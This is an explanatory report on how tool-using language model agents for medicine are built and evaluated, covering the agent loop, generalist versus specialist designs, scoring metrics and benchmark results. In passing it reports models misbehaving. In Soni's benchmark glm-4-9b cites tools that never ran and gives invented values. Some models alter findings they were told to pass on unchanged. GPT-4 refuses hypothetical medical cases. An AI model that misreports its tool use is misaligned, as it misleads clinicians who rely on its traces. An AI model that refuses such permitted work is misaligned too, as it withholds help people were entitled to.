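# Tool-using language model agents in medicine: how they are built and how reliable they have proved

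## What a tool-using medical agent is

A tool-using medical agent is a system in which a language model works on a patient case by calling other software and combining the results. That software may be a program that reads X-rays, a risk calculator, a search over treatment guidelines or the hospital's own record system. To answer whether a patient's kidneys can cope with a certain drug dose, the agent can look up the latest blood result, run the standard kidney formula on it and check the drug's label. The first wave of these systems appeared in 2024. By July 2026, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) had counted 557 studies in *Agentic AI in medicine*, using a fairly broad definition. Most of the studies tested their systems on public question sets, simulated patients or old records.

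### Language models and tool calls

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to an input. Developers train it on large amounts of text, and often images, mostly by having it predict the next word. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about untreated prostate cancer that breaks off just before the level of PSA, a blood marker of prostate disease. The model learns to rate "elevated" as more likely than "low". From many such predictions, it learns a good deal of medicine. But its training does not cover anything published afterward, and when it lacks the relevant knowledge it may still produce a confident false statement, called a hallucination. Early models were also poor at arithmetic, which far simpler programs do perfectly.

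Tools are the remedy. A tool is any outside software that the model can call, and a tool call is a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Suppose the tool estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood (creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove). An invented call and its reply might look like this:

```
call:   creatinine_clearance(age=70, sex="male", weight_kg=72, creatinine_mg_dl=1.4)
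reply:  50 mL/min
```

The calculator has applied a standard formula for men, (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), which here gives 70 × 72 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 50 mL/min. The model left the arithmetic to the calculator, but it had to choose the formula, find the four inputs in the case and put each in the right slot, which leaves plenty of room for error. Many laboratories report creatinine in a different unit, in which the same blood sample reads 124. If the model enters 124 instead of 1.4, the calculator returns about 0.6 mL/min, which would mean almost no kidney function. For this reason, Truhn and Kather want the code around each tool to check units and plausible ranges.

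According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only requests a tool, such as a calculator; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run it and return the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange: the application sends the question with a list of available tools, receives a call, runs it, and sends back the output so that the model can write its reply. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, calls the surrounding program the harness. The harness matters a good deal in a hospital because it determines which tools and data the model can access, which actions need a person's approval, and what is logged.

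### The agent loop

In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop, where it selects an action, receives the result and selects again until it gives an answer. A single call does not meet this definition.

In the same invented kidney case, the model is now told only to check whether a 70-year-old man is on the right dose of an antibiotic. It requests his latest creatinine and weight, and the record returns a creatinine from this morning but a weight from three years ago. The model then requests the recent nursing notes, which give his weight as 72 kg. It uses the calculator to get a creatinine clearance of 50, looks up the drug's label, finds that the dose should be reduced when clearance is under 60, and recommends a lower dose. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and the model made the second request to the record only because the first returned an old weight.

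Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the loop in a compact notation. At step *t* the agent has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which is everything it has observed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far, and a policy π(a_t | c_t) that gives the probability of each possible next action. In a language model agent the context is simply the text in the model's input, and the model is the policy. Yao and colleagues then widened the set of actions to include written thoughts. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, so later choices can build on it.

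In this notation, every choice depends on the whole context, so a wrong entry at step one is still there at step five. If the record had returned another patient's creatinine, the calculation, the label search and the final recommendation would all have been based on it. As Fan and colleagues point out, the final answer could still be fluent and coherent.

In this loop, the orchestrator is the language model in its role of deciding which tools to call and combining their results. The underlying model is the specific product in that role, such as GPT-4o. A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls, results and written reasoning, which investigators read when something has gone wrong.

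### Memory, retrieved documents and agents

People often confuse agents with two simpler arrangements. In the simplest, the model answers using only what it learned in training. An oncologist can ask about the side effects of a chemotherapy drug and get a decent summary, but it will not include a safety warning issued last month.

The next arrangement adds retrieval. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of documents, such as a maintained database of cancer drugs, and adds the passages that best match the question to the model's input so that the model can base its answer on them. The hospital can update the collection without retraining the model, and the reader can check the passages. Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Truhn and Kather warn that a model may still attribute a statement to the wrong source or confuse drugs with similar names.

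In basic retrieval, the system follows steps fixed by its designer, searching once and then answering. An agent can take several kinds of action, of which searching is one, and the model chooses among them as it works. It decides whether to search, what query to use, and whether the first results were good enough.

The boundary between agents and other systems is blurry in practice, and the size of the literature depends on where reviewers draw it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, accept a system that has any one of four features: steps that feed later steps, calls to outside tools, a memory of the task, or several cooperating roles. They exclude models that only answer medical questions, and count 223 studies. Fan and colleagues use a similar list and count 557, and they report that an earlier review with a stricter definition found seven.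 Ahn places a model that makes a tool call before answering one level below an agent, which must hold a goal over several rounds of action and result. Ahn's definition seems better for judging reliability, because errors can build on each other over several rounds.

An agent also differs from a generalist model such as Google's Med-PaLM M, which handles many kinds of medical data without calling specialist tools.

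### Four kinds of tool

Many of the tools that medical agents call do calculation, retrieval or image analysis. Calculation tools compute risk scores, doses and disease stages from numbers in the case. Ahn's rule of thumb is that a validated tool should do any exact computation, while the language model only chooses the tool and explains the result. Retrieval tools search guidelines, drug labels and research papers. Image-analysis tools are usually separate neural networks, each with a narrow task such as outlining a tumour on a scan or flagging fluid around the lungs. Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent combined all three types, including a network that predicts genetic changes in a tumour from a microscope slide.

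Record tools connect the agent to the electronic health record, the hospital's database of notes, results, prescriptions and orders. If an agent that can only read the record misreads a potassium result, it gives bad advice, which a doctor may catch, but an agent that can also write to the record can turn the same mistake into an order. Research so far has focused mainly on looking up information. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, graded 49 studies and found that about 76% fully implemented the use of outside knowledge, while about 59% had nothing for planning treatment or prescribing.

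### Where the idea came from

Two general-purpose papers are the usual starting points. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues gave a model a few worked examples of the loop and a simple Wikipedia search. Compared with the same model reasoning from memory, ReAct did better at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that need several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). The kinds of error differed more. In a hand-checked sample of wrong answers to the multi-fact questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures came from faulty reasoning (47%) and useless searches (23%), with ambiguous answer keys behind most of the rest. A few months later, in *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to insert its own calls to a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, keeping for training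 only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. Yao and colleagues' explanation of ReAct's success has not held up so well. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains on planning tasks to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem, and found no benefit from interleaving thought and action as such.

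The loop caught on in medicine anyway, probably because it closely resembles clinical work. Doctors already use calculators, staging systems and guidelines. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a physician repeatedly gathering information, ordering tests and reasoning over the results until confident enough to treat, and doing nearly all of this inside the electronic record.

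### How studies score an agent

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most natural measure, but it can be misleading for rare findings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. One program answers "no" every time. Another reports a collapsed lung on 30 films and is right on 15 of them.

| Program | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
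|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Reads the film | 15 | 5 | 15 | 98% | 75% | 50% | 0.60 |

The two have the same accuracy even though one is worthless. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real findings that the program caught, here 15 of 20. Precision is the share of reported findings that were real, here 15 of 30. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and stays close to the lower of the two, so a program needs to do well on both to get a high F1. F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept for a collapsed lung.

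Real X-rays can show many findings at once, so the F1 score for the same output depends on how a study averages. Suppose ten patients all have an enlarged heart and one of them also has a collapsed lung. A program reports all ten enlarged hearts but misses the collapsed lung. Averaged over findings (the "macro" average), its F1 is 1 for hearts and 0 for lungs, which gives 0.50. Averaged over cases, nine patients score 1 and the tenth scores 0.67, which gives 0.97. The "micro" average pools every finding from every patient before computing a single F1, which gives 0.95. The macro average gives a rare disease the same weight as a common one, while the other two let common findings dominate, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which average was used.

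All these measures grade the final answer. An agent may reach a correct diagnosis after calling the wrong imaging tool or misreading its output. Fan and colleagues argue for also scoring the tool calls and intermediate results.

### From prepared cases to patients

Nearly all the evidence in this field comes from prepared cases, which researchers wrote or selected beforehand with the right answer already known. These cases can show whether an agent picks sensible tools, combines them properly and reaches the correct diagnosis. But the information the agent needs is usually available, and nobody is treated based on its answer. On a ward, a patient's weight may be missing from every note, and the doctor may overrule good advice or follow bad advice. Completing a whole clinical workflow on prepared cases therefore does not show that a system helps patients or spares them harm. The main question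 about medical agents is how far the evidence shows that they do.

Clinical language models in general have rarely been tested in randomised trials. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers enrol participants first and then assign the new tool at random. Trial results can also differ from what benchmark scores suggest. Fan and colleagues cite two randomised studies of physicians with access to a language model. One found better decisions about managing patients, and the other found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning.

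## One model for every kind of data, or a language model that calls specialist tools

Developers who want a language model to work with X-rays have two main options. They can train a generalist model that takes both images and text as input. Or they can build an agent, in which the language model calls a specialist program to analyze the X-ray and receives the result, usually as a few words or numbers. The two designs fail in different ways, and hospitals have to check them differently.

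### Med-PaLM M

Google's Med-PaLM M is a generalist model that takes one input and writes one reply, although lists of medical agents often include it. Tu, Azizi and colleagues (*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, 2023) made it by further training PaLM-E, a general model that joins a language model to an image encoder.

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces of words that it converts into lists of numbers. The image encoder converts a picture into the same kind of lists, so an image can be placed in the middle of a sentence. For a chest X-ray report, the input consisted of written instructions, the view and the reason for the examination, the image tokens and a request to describe the findings. For variant calling, which means finding where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, the model also received the genomic data as an image, which it sorted into one of three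 classes. All output was text, so the model diagnosed skin conditions by choosing from a written list.

Tu and colleagues trained the model on 14 tasks at once: three sets of medical questions, three sets of questions about images, summarising radiology reports, writing chest X-ray reports, five kinds of image classification, and variant calling. They built it in three sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In the table, AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

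| Parameters (billions) | Language part | Image encoder | Exam questions right | Mammogram grading (AUC) | Report preferred to radiologist's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 29.2% | 66.3% | 34.05% |
| 84 | 62 | 22 | 46.1% | 71.8% | 40.50% |
| 562 | 540 | 22 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 32.00% |

Enlarging Med-PaLM M's language model helped a lot with exam questions, but it didn't improve results on mammograms when the image encoder stayed the same size. Tu and colleagues suspect that the encoder was the bottleneck. The model's best version beat the earlier result on five of the twelve tasks that had one. Tu and colleagues call its results on the other seven "competitive", which is generous for the exam questions, where a text-only Google model had scored 86.5%.

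The last column comes from a blind rating of 246 old chest X-rays by four thoracic radiologists in India. For each film, one of them ranked the original radiologist's description of the findings against one from each of the model's three sizes. The 40.50% became the headline figure, but it also means raters preferred the radiologist's report in about 60% of its pairings with the best version. Among all four descriptions, the original ranked first in 37.14% of cases and the 84-billion-parameter version's in 25.78%. In a separate rating, that version averaged 0.25 errors and 0.12 omissions per report. The choice of cases also favored the model, which had trained on single images. Tu and colleagues therefore left out films whose original report mentioned several views or an earlier examination, although comparing a film with the last one is a large part of a radiologist's work.

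### What newer models achieve on images

Google's current equivalent is MedGemma, which anyone can download. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters, the smaller of which is less than 1% of the size of the largest Med-PaLM M. Expert raters judged 81% of MedGemma's chest X-ray reports likely to lead to the same clinical decisions as the original report, or better ones, but for abnormal X-rays they rated the wording of only 49% of its reports as equal or superior to the original. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model from 2025, the 27-billion-parameter version did much better on tissue slides (71.6% against 42.7%) and retinal photographs (75.3% against 27.7%), but worse on skin conditions (71.7% against 81.0%).

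General-purpose models have since improved quickly on hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult scans and X-rays in September. The best, GPT-5, scored about 30%, while radiologists scored 83%. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% on the same cases, above the trainees' 45% (CRASH Lab, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). On the second version of the test, which has 200 cases, Gemini 3 Pro's raw accuracy was close to that of the radiologists (The Decoder, *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*). The gap was wider under a scoring rule that deducts points for confident mistakes, with radiologists scoring 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scoring 758.

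Models trained for medicine scored much lower on that test. Medical training may help more with classifying common kinds of image than with difficult diagnoses, although the two evaluations covered different models and tasks.

### MedVersa, a design in between

*MedVersa* (2024) describes a system in which a trained language model either answers by itself or calls one of three vision modules. One module draws boxes around abnormalities, another outlines organs or lesions on flat images, and the third outlines them on three-dimensional scans.

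Suppose a user asks the system to locate pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on an X-ray. The language model writes the name of each finding, followed by a tag for either "absent" or "detect". At each "detect" tag, the system passes the embedding (the list of numbers the language model has computed at that point from the image and the question) to the detection module, which turns it into the coordinates of a box. The language model therefore determines whether a finding is present, and the module only locates it. For written tasks such as reports, the language model works alone.

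An ordinary agent exchanges short requests and answers with its tools. An embedding can carry much more, including details that nobody thought to put into words, but a doctor cannot read it. The modules also have to be trained together with the rest of the system, so a hospital could not quickly swap in another company's detector, although *MedVersa* presents them as easy to replace. The paper concedes that interactions between the parts can obscure the reasons for a diagnosis.

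In its developers' tests, radiologists judged MedVersa's reports to match or exceed human ones in 71% of cases, and the system beat the previous best results on nine tasks. These results show that a joint system can compete with specialist models, but not whether delegating by embedding works better than delegating by text.

### The case for specialist tools

The best practical argument for separate tools is probably that they are easier to maintain. If a hospital finds that its lung-nodule detector misses small nodules, it can install a better detector and keep its other tools. Fixing the same problem in a generalist model requires further training, which may also change how the model reads hearts and ribs. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which presents a chest X-ray agent, also lists not having to retrain one large model as an advantage.

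Each tool also has a defined job, so testers know which images to collect and what counts as a correct answer. Researchers quoted in CLP's *How will generalist medical AI change diagnostics medicine* warn that generalist models will be uniquely difficult to validate because they do so many things. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) add in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* that American and European device rules favour products with a single purpose. They also doubt that a generalist can yet match the specialist models used in precision medicine.

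Tool outputs can also make an answer easier to check. In one of Ferber and colleagues' cancer cases, the agent used a program to outline the tumour on scans from two dates, then a calculator to find that the outlined area had grown by a factor of 3.89. A doctor who doubts this can look at both outlines and redo the division. If a generalist model only writes "the tumour has grown", the doctor has no intermediate results to check.

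How much a doctor can check depends on the tool. A classifier that returns "enlarged heart, 0.91" is a separate program, but its answer is as opaque as a generalist model's. *CXReasonAgent* criticizes earlier agents for this, because their tools typically returned a finding or a region without the measurement and clinical criteria behind it. Its own tools return the measurement and draw it on the X-ray.

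### The case for one model

When a tool reports its results as short text, some information is lost. If a classifier covers 14 findings and the patient has a fifteenth, an orchestrator that receives only the 14 scores cannot recover the missing finding, however much medicine it knows. *CARE-X* (2026) raises this objection to CXReasonAgent, whose language model receives features computed by the tools but not the image.

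Some makers of narrow tools now share this view. Harrison.ai, which sells software that detects set lists of findings, explains in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that detection is only one part of writing a radiology report. A radiologist also weighs the clinical history and compares earlier images. The company is now building one radiology model to handle all of this. It has an interest in promoting the new model, but its argument also acknowledges the limits of the products it already sells.

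A generalist model still loses information, but at a different point. Med-PaLM M shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which could easily erase a hairline fracture or a cluster of tiny calcifications in a breast. MedGemma uses 896 × 896 pixels. A specialist tool can work at whatever resolution its task needs.

A single model also avoids routing errors, which are failures to call the right tool with the right inputs. Ferber and colleagues' agent, built on GPT-4, missed 8 of the 64 tool calls that its cases required. With Llama-3 70B as the underlying model, it completed only 39.1% of the required calls, and with Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. All three models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail.

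General-purpose models are also improving quickly. The best score on the first RadLE test rose from about 30% to 51% in roughly two months, without anyone building a new radiology tool. Agents benefit too, because developers can use the newer model as the orchestrator. But as the orchestrator gets better at reading images, a specialist tool has to be more accurate to be worth calling.

### Validating the parts and validating the whole

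Supporters of orchestration sometimes go further and suggest that a system made of validated tools is itself validated. This does not follow. For a case that needs one tool, and ignoring lucky escapes, the chance of a correct result is

P(correct) = P(right call) × P(tool is right, given the right call) × P(result used properly, given that it is right).

Testing the tool alone measures only the middle factor. Suppose that factor is 95%, the agent makes the right call 87.5% of the time, as Ferber and colleagues' agent did, and it uses correct results properly 95% of the time. The chance that a step succeeds is then 0.875 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 79%. If a case needs three such steps and the errors are independent, all three succeed about 49% of the time, compared with 86% if only the tools could make errors. An agent might do better if it notices an implausible result and tries another tool,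 or worse if one mistake makes the next more likely.

Even the middle factor, the detector's 95%, may not carry over, because it holds for the kind of image the detector was tested on, say upright films of adults. An agent might send it a film of a child, or of a patient lying down in intensive care. *X-Ragent* (2026) criticises general tool-using agents for not considering whether a medical tool suits the way an image was taken.

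*ABRA* (2026) comes close to a direct test. Its radiology tasks require language models to operate an image viewer, mark abnormalities and assign BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for breast imaging. In one condition, the models received the correct findings, as if from perfect tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 on both marking and grading, and most of the others came close. But even with the correct findings, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.69 and 0.58, and some smaller models altered findings they were supposed to pass on unchanged.

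Without the supplied findings, scores for marking abnormalities fell sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped to 0.02, and Gemini 3 Flash had the best score at 0.25. At least on these tasks, most current models have far more trouble finding an abnormality than handling the finding afterwards. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are odd, since it had the highest raw accuracy on the second RadLE test. Reading images well and reliably passing on someone else's findings seem to be partly separate abilities, which is another reason to test the combination.

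Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that evaluation has to cover the reliability of the integrated system as well as the individual model. Testing the parts still helps to locate faults and keeps bad tools out. But the hospital would need to test the agent again after replacing its nodule detector, which makes replacing tools one by one less convenient. Generalist models face a similar problem, because good scores on 14 tasks do not show that a model will do well on a fifteenth.

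### Head-to-head comparisons

Direct comparisons of the two designs are rare, and those that look direct usually test something else. Ferber and colleagues compared their agent with GPT-4 alone on 20 realistic simulated cancer cases, for which experts had listed 109 points that a good answer should contain. The agent covered 87.2% of them and GPT-4 alone covered 30.3%. But GPT-4 alone had neither the image tools nor the document search, and in some cases it replied that it could not solve the problem. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of having tools and documents over having neither. A generalist model trained to read the scans and slides itself might have done much better than GPT-4.

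Sellergren and colleagues list scores for MedVersa and MedGemma on chest X-ray reports, based on how well the findings in a generated report match those in the original. MedVersa scored 30.0 and a MedGemma model tuned for the task scored 30.3. These scores do not compare delegation with a single model, because MedVersa does not call its vision modules when it writes reports. Sellergren and colleagues also caution that such scores may not be directly comparable, because studies include different cases. Evaluations of image-reading agents such as MedRAX, which works on chest X-rays, come closer to comparing the two approaches.

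A fair test would give the same underlying model the same images, with and without specialist tools, and count the errors the tools removed and the errors they introduced. Until someone does this across several kinds of medical data, claims that either design is generally better go beyond the evidence. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, propose a framework for choosing between a single model and an agent according to the complexity and risk of the task. The advice is sensible, but they have not tested it.

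Developers have started to combine the two designs. *CARE-X* gives the model the image and also lets it call measurement tools, so the model can recognise the view of an X-ray itself and leave the measuring to a program. Sellergren and colleagues suggest using MedGemma as a tool inside larger agents, and *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) does so. It trains an agent to learn which tools are reliable for which kind of question. In one example, the agent correctly accepted MedGemma's answer over that of Lingshu, another medical model, even though Lingshu had justified its answer in more detail.

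## How an agent chooses tools and chains their results

Researchers can score how well a language model chooses and uses tools separately from the quality of the tools themselves. The scores vary a lot between models and, more surprisingly, between test set-ups using the same model.

### One pass through the loop

In each pass through the loop, the model has to recognise that it needs a tool, pick one, find the inputs in the case, write the call, read the result and decide what to do next. Short tasks make it easier to see which step went wrong. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks from five fields, including medicine. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool that returned a value it was unlikely to guess, so the answer showed whether the model had used it. The best model, Grok-4.3, handled 86.3% of these tasks properly. It skipped the tool in 11.8%, ignored the result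 in 1.7% and added invented details in 0.1%. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models.

Soni also ran glm-4-9b, which never made a proper tool call on the tasks that needed one. Some of its answers still cited a tool and gave plausible values, so a reader could tell that no tool had run only by checking the trace.

Wrong inputs can be just as hard to notice, because the tool may accept them. Many hospital record systems exchange data in a standard format called FHIR. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that one malformed FHIR search term can return an empty list without an error message. An agent that searched for a patient's potassium under the wrong code might conclude that nobody had measured it.

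### Fixed sequences, free choice and written plans

The simplest way to control the loop is for the developer to fix the sequence of steps in advance, leaving few decisions to the model. To check whether a tumour has grown, the program might outline it on two scans, divide one area by the other, search the guidelines and write the answer. Testers know which steps will run, and the model cannot skip one. But if the second scan is missing, or shows a new tumour somewhere else, the program can respond only if the developer planned for that case.

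ReAct, the loop introduced earlier, lets the model choose freely at each step. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) prefers it for workflows in which users correct their inputs or the agent has to revise an earlier decision. However, the model rereads the whole history before every choice, which takes a lot of computation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), such agents can also be short-sighted and get stuck in loops.

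A third option is for the model to write a complete plan for the case and a simpler program to carry it out. This costs less to run, and steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) argues for this approach where the workflow is largely predictable, because rethinking the strategy after every result then adds little. However, the plan may become useless if an early step fails. Developers can require the model to replan after a failure, but that only helps if the program detects the failure.

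Few studies compare agent designs that use the same tools. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a ReAct agent with a model that had the same tools but wrote its whole plan as a program before seeing any results. On average, the planner performed between ReAct and a model without tools, although the two tool-using designs behaved quite differently on some tasks. This isn't enough evidence to recommend one design for medicine in general. A fixed sequence probably suits checking a drug dose against kidney function, where the steps are nearly the same every time, but not working out why a patient is breathless, where each result changes which test is worth doing next.

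Many systems mix these designs. Developers can also train the model's choices by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs.

### Learning from earlier attempts

A model can also guide itself by reflection, which means reviewing a previous attempt, writing down what went wrong, and using the notes next time. In *REFLECTOOL*, Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a clinical agent around this idea and tested it on 18 sets of tasks, including exam questions, medical images, calculations and searches of patient databases.

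One agent first practises on a small set of tasks with known answers. It attempts a task, compares its result with the right answer, writes a suggestion and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the system stores the trace. It also compares the two attempts and writes advice about each tool, such as to check a retrieved document against another source.

When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves similar successful traces to use as worked examples. A verifier, which is the language model with different instructions, then applies the stored advice to each proposed call. In one version the verifier rewrites the call's inputs, and in the other it chooses among several candidate calls.

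With Qwen2-72B as the underlying model, the two versions averaged 59.4 and 59.7 points, against 53.3 for ReAct and 56.4 for Reflexion, an earlier reflection method. The share of tasks with a tool-selection error fell from 4.03% under ReAct to 0.15% and 0.08%. But Liao and colleagues counted only obvious mismatches as selection errors, such as calling an image reader when there was no image. They also removed the image tools from tasks that did not involve images, which made the choice easier for every agent.

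Much of ReflecTool's gain may come from its stored examples of similar cases solved successfully, which seem to help other agents too. On a subset of the tasks, Liao and colleagues gave the rival methods these examples without the advice about tools. ReAct's score rose from 57.5 to 60.7 and Reflexion's from 56.9 to 62.2. How much the verifier adds depends on how it works. The version of ReflecTool that chooses among candidates still came first with 63.3, but the version that rewrites inputs scored 59.8, below both rivals.

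In one example, the Reflexion and ReflecTool agents were asked whether well-differentiated small liver cancer is clinically early cancer. Both began with the same search, which returned nothing useful. Reflexion then fell back on general knowledge and answered "maybe". ReflecTool revised the search by adding "clinically early cancer", found a paper that addressed the question, and correctly answered "no". This test was fairly easy because the paper's title was the question itself, and a doctor's question rarely matches the wording of a paper so closely.

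Practice also requires known answers, and the right answer to a treatment question may take months to emerge. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can reach the right answer by faulty steps. The system would then store those steps as an example to follow.

### One patient in the GPT-4 oncology agent

Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent combines several of these designs. GPT-4 writes an initial plan and then chooses tools freely over several rounds, with at most ten tools per run. The program then always performs a guideline search.

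Patient X is a fictional cancer patient whose file includes two dated scans, the position of the tumour, and two genetic changes, a BRAF V600E mutation and a CD74–ROS1 fusion. To find out whether the disease has progressed, the agent finds the scans and orders them by the dates in their file names. It sends each scan, with the tumour's position, to MedSAM, a program that outlines whatever lies inside a given box. MedSAM returns an area for each scan, and the agent passes both areas to a calculator, which gives the growth factor of 3.89 mentioned earlier.

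Doctors usually judge tumour growth by diameter and count an increase of 20% as progression. If the tumour kept its shape, an area 3.89 times as large means a diameter about twice as large (√3.89 ≈ 1.97). A 20% increase in diameter means an area ratio of only 1.2² = 1.44, so the growth would still count as progression if the measured ratio were too high by a factor of up to about 2.7. A case near the threshold would leave far less room for error. Ferber and colleagues had no expert outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they judged MedSAM by whether it led to the right clinical conclusion.

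The agent also looks up the two genetic changes in OncoKB, a database that links changes in tumour DNA to drugs and the evidence for them. It searches PubMed and Google, and runs models that predict mutations from an image of the tumour tissue. For patient X, these predictions did not match the mutations reported in the file. The agent pointed out the conflict, recommended further genetic testing and outlined treatments for the possible results. This behaviour is desirable, but patient X was one of two cases in which people had stepped in to prompt the agent to use tools.

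For the guideline search, GPT-4 breaks the question into up to 12 narrower ones. For each, the system finds the 40 closest passages in a collection of about 6,800 medical documents, and a second model reorders them and keeps the best ten. GPT-4 then plans the answer, writes it with a citation for each statement, and checks the statements against the cited passages once before finishing.

### What the experts counted

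The 20 constructed cases mostly involved cancers of the digestive system and averaged three or four subtasks each. Four clinicians with oncology expertise graded the answers independently. The majority decided each grade, and ties went to the worse one.

| What the experts graded | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls made successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Statements that were correct | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
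| Statements that were wrong but not harmful | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Statements that were potentially harmful | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |
| Expected points covered | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |

GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of the expected points. The article's abstract describes the 91.0% as the share of cases with correct conclusions, but the experts graded individual statements, about 12 per case. Six of the 245 statements were potentially harmful, which here means something like recommending a treatment that the patient should not receive. If each came from a different patient, they would affect six of the 20 cases.

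The citations were less reliable than the statements. About a quarter did not support the sentences they followed, usually because the cited passage was irrelevant, and only four citations contradicted the sentence. A doctor would therefore have to check the sources, which reduces the time saved.

The evaluation was only partly blinded, though Ferber and colleagues call it blinded. The experts decided which tools and points each case required before they saw the agent's responses, but they knew what they were grading when they scored the results.

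People had also done some of the work beforehand. A radiologist who did not know the rest of the study chose most of the image slices, and the agent received only one or two per patient. A CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, and finding the one that shows the tumour is part of reading the scan. The team had also already converted the tissue images into numerical features, which is the slow first stage of the analysis. This matters less, because a hospital could automate that stage.

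GPT-4 also sometimes refused to handle medical images or questions, even though the team presented the patients as hypothetical. The team discarded those runs and repeated them until the model answered. The scores are therefore based on one completed run per case and leave out refusals, which would be failures in a hospital. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* concludes that the study demonstrates technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness, which seems right.

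### Open models then and now

Hospitals have reason to want open models because they can download them and run them on their own computers, without sending patient data to a company. Ferber and colleagues tested two open models from that period on the same 64 required tool calls. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Underlying model | Call succeeded | Called, but failed | Never called |
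|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 27 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 32 | 27 |

GPT-4's only error with the required calls was omitting some of them. The open models often chose the right tool but gave it missing or invalid inputs, which could crash the program. Llama-3 also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed. It ran calculations on meaningless numbers and sent MedSAM made-up tumour positions.

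Newer open models can match some commercial ones. In Soni's test, the open model Qwen3.6-27B used tools properly in 79.3% of the tasks that needed them, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79.3%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (79.1%). Unnecessary calls persisted in the Llama family for at least one more version. Llama-3.1 70B called a tool in 78% of the tasks that did not need one, while Qwen2.5-72B never did, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. However, Soni's tasks do not involve chains of calls, and only a fifth of them are medical.

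Results on longer medical tasks look much worse. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 tasks with scans, tissue images and reports, which required about three tool steps each. GPT-5.4 had the best score for final answers, 31.5%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B reached 27.8%. In 99.2% of the runs, the model made fewer tool calls than the reference solution, and 64.2% of the runs included an error in the format or handling of a call.

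When Ashraf and colleagues specified which tool to use next, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3% to 66.4% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 21.6% to 49.5%. The models still had to supply the inputs and write the answer, so much of the original difficulty was in choosing tools and deciding when to continue.

GPT-5.4 Mini did well in Soni's test, but in MedCTA it followed the required format only 5.4% of the time and chose the right tool in 6.7% of steps. MedCTA's tasks were harder, and its models were connected to their tools differently. Soni used the standard tool-calling interfaces, whereas Ashraf and colleagues used ReAct-style prompts in a separate agent framework. A good part of the gap is probably due to this difference in harness rather than to the model itself.

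In MedCTA's set-up, tools made two models worse. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it looked at the images and answered without tools, almost twice its score as an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 47.7% without tools to 23.1% as an agent.

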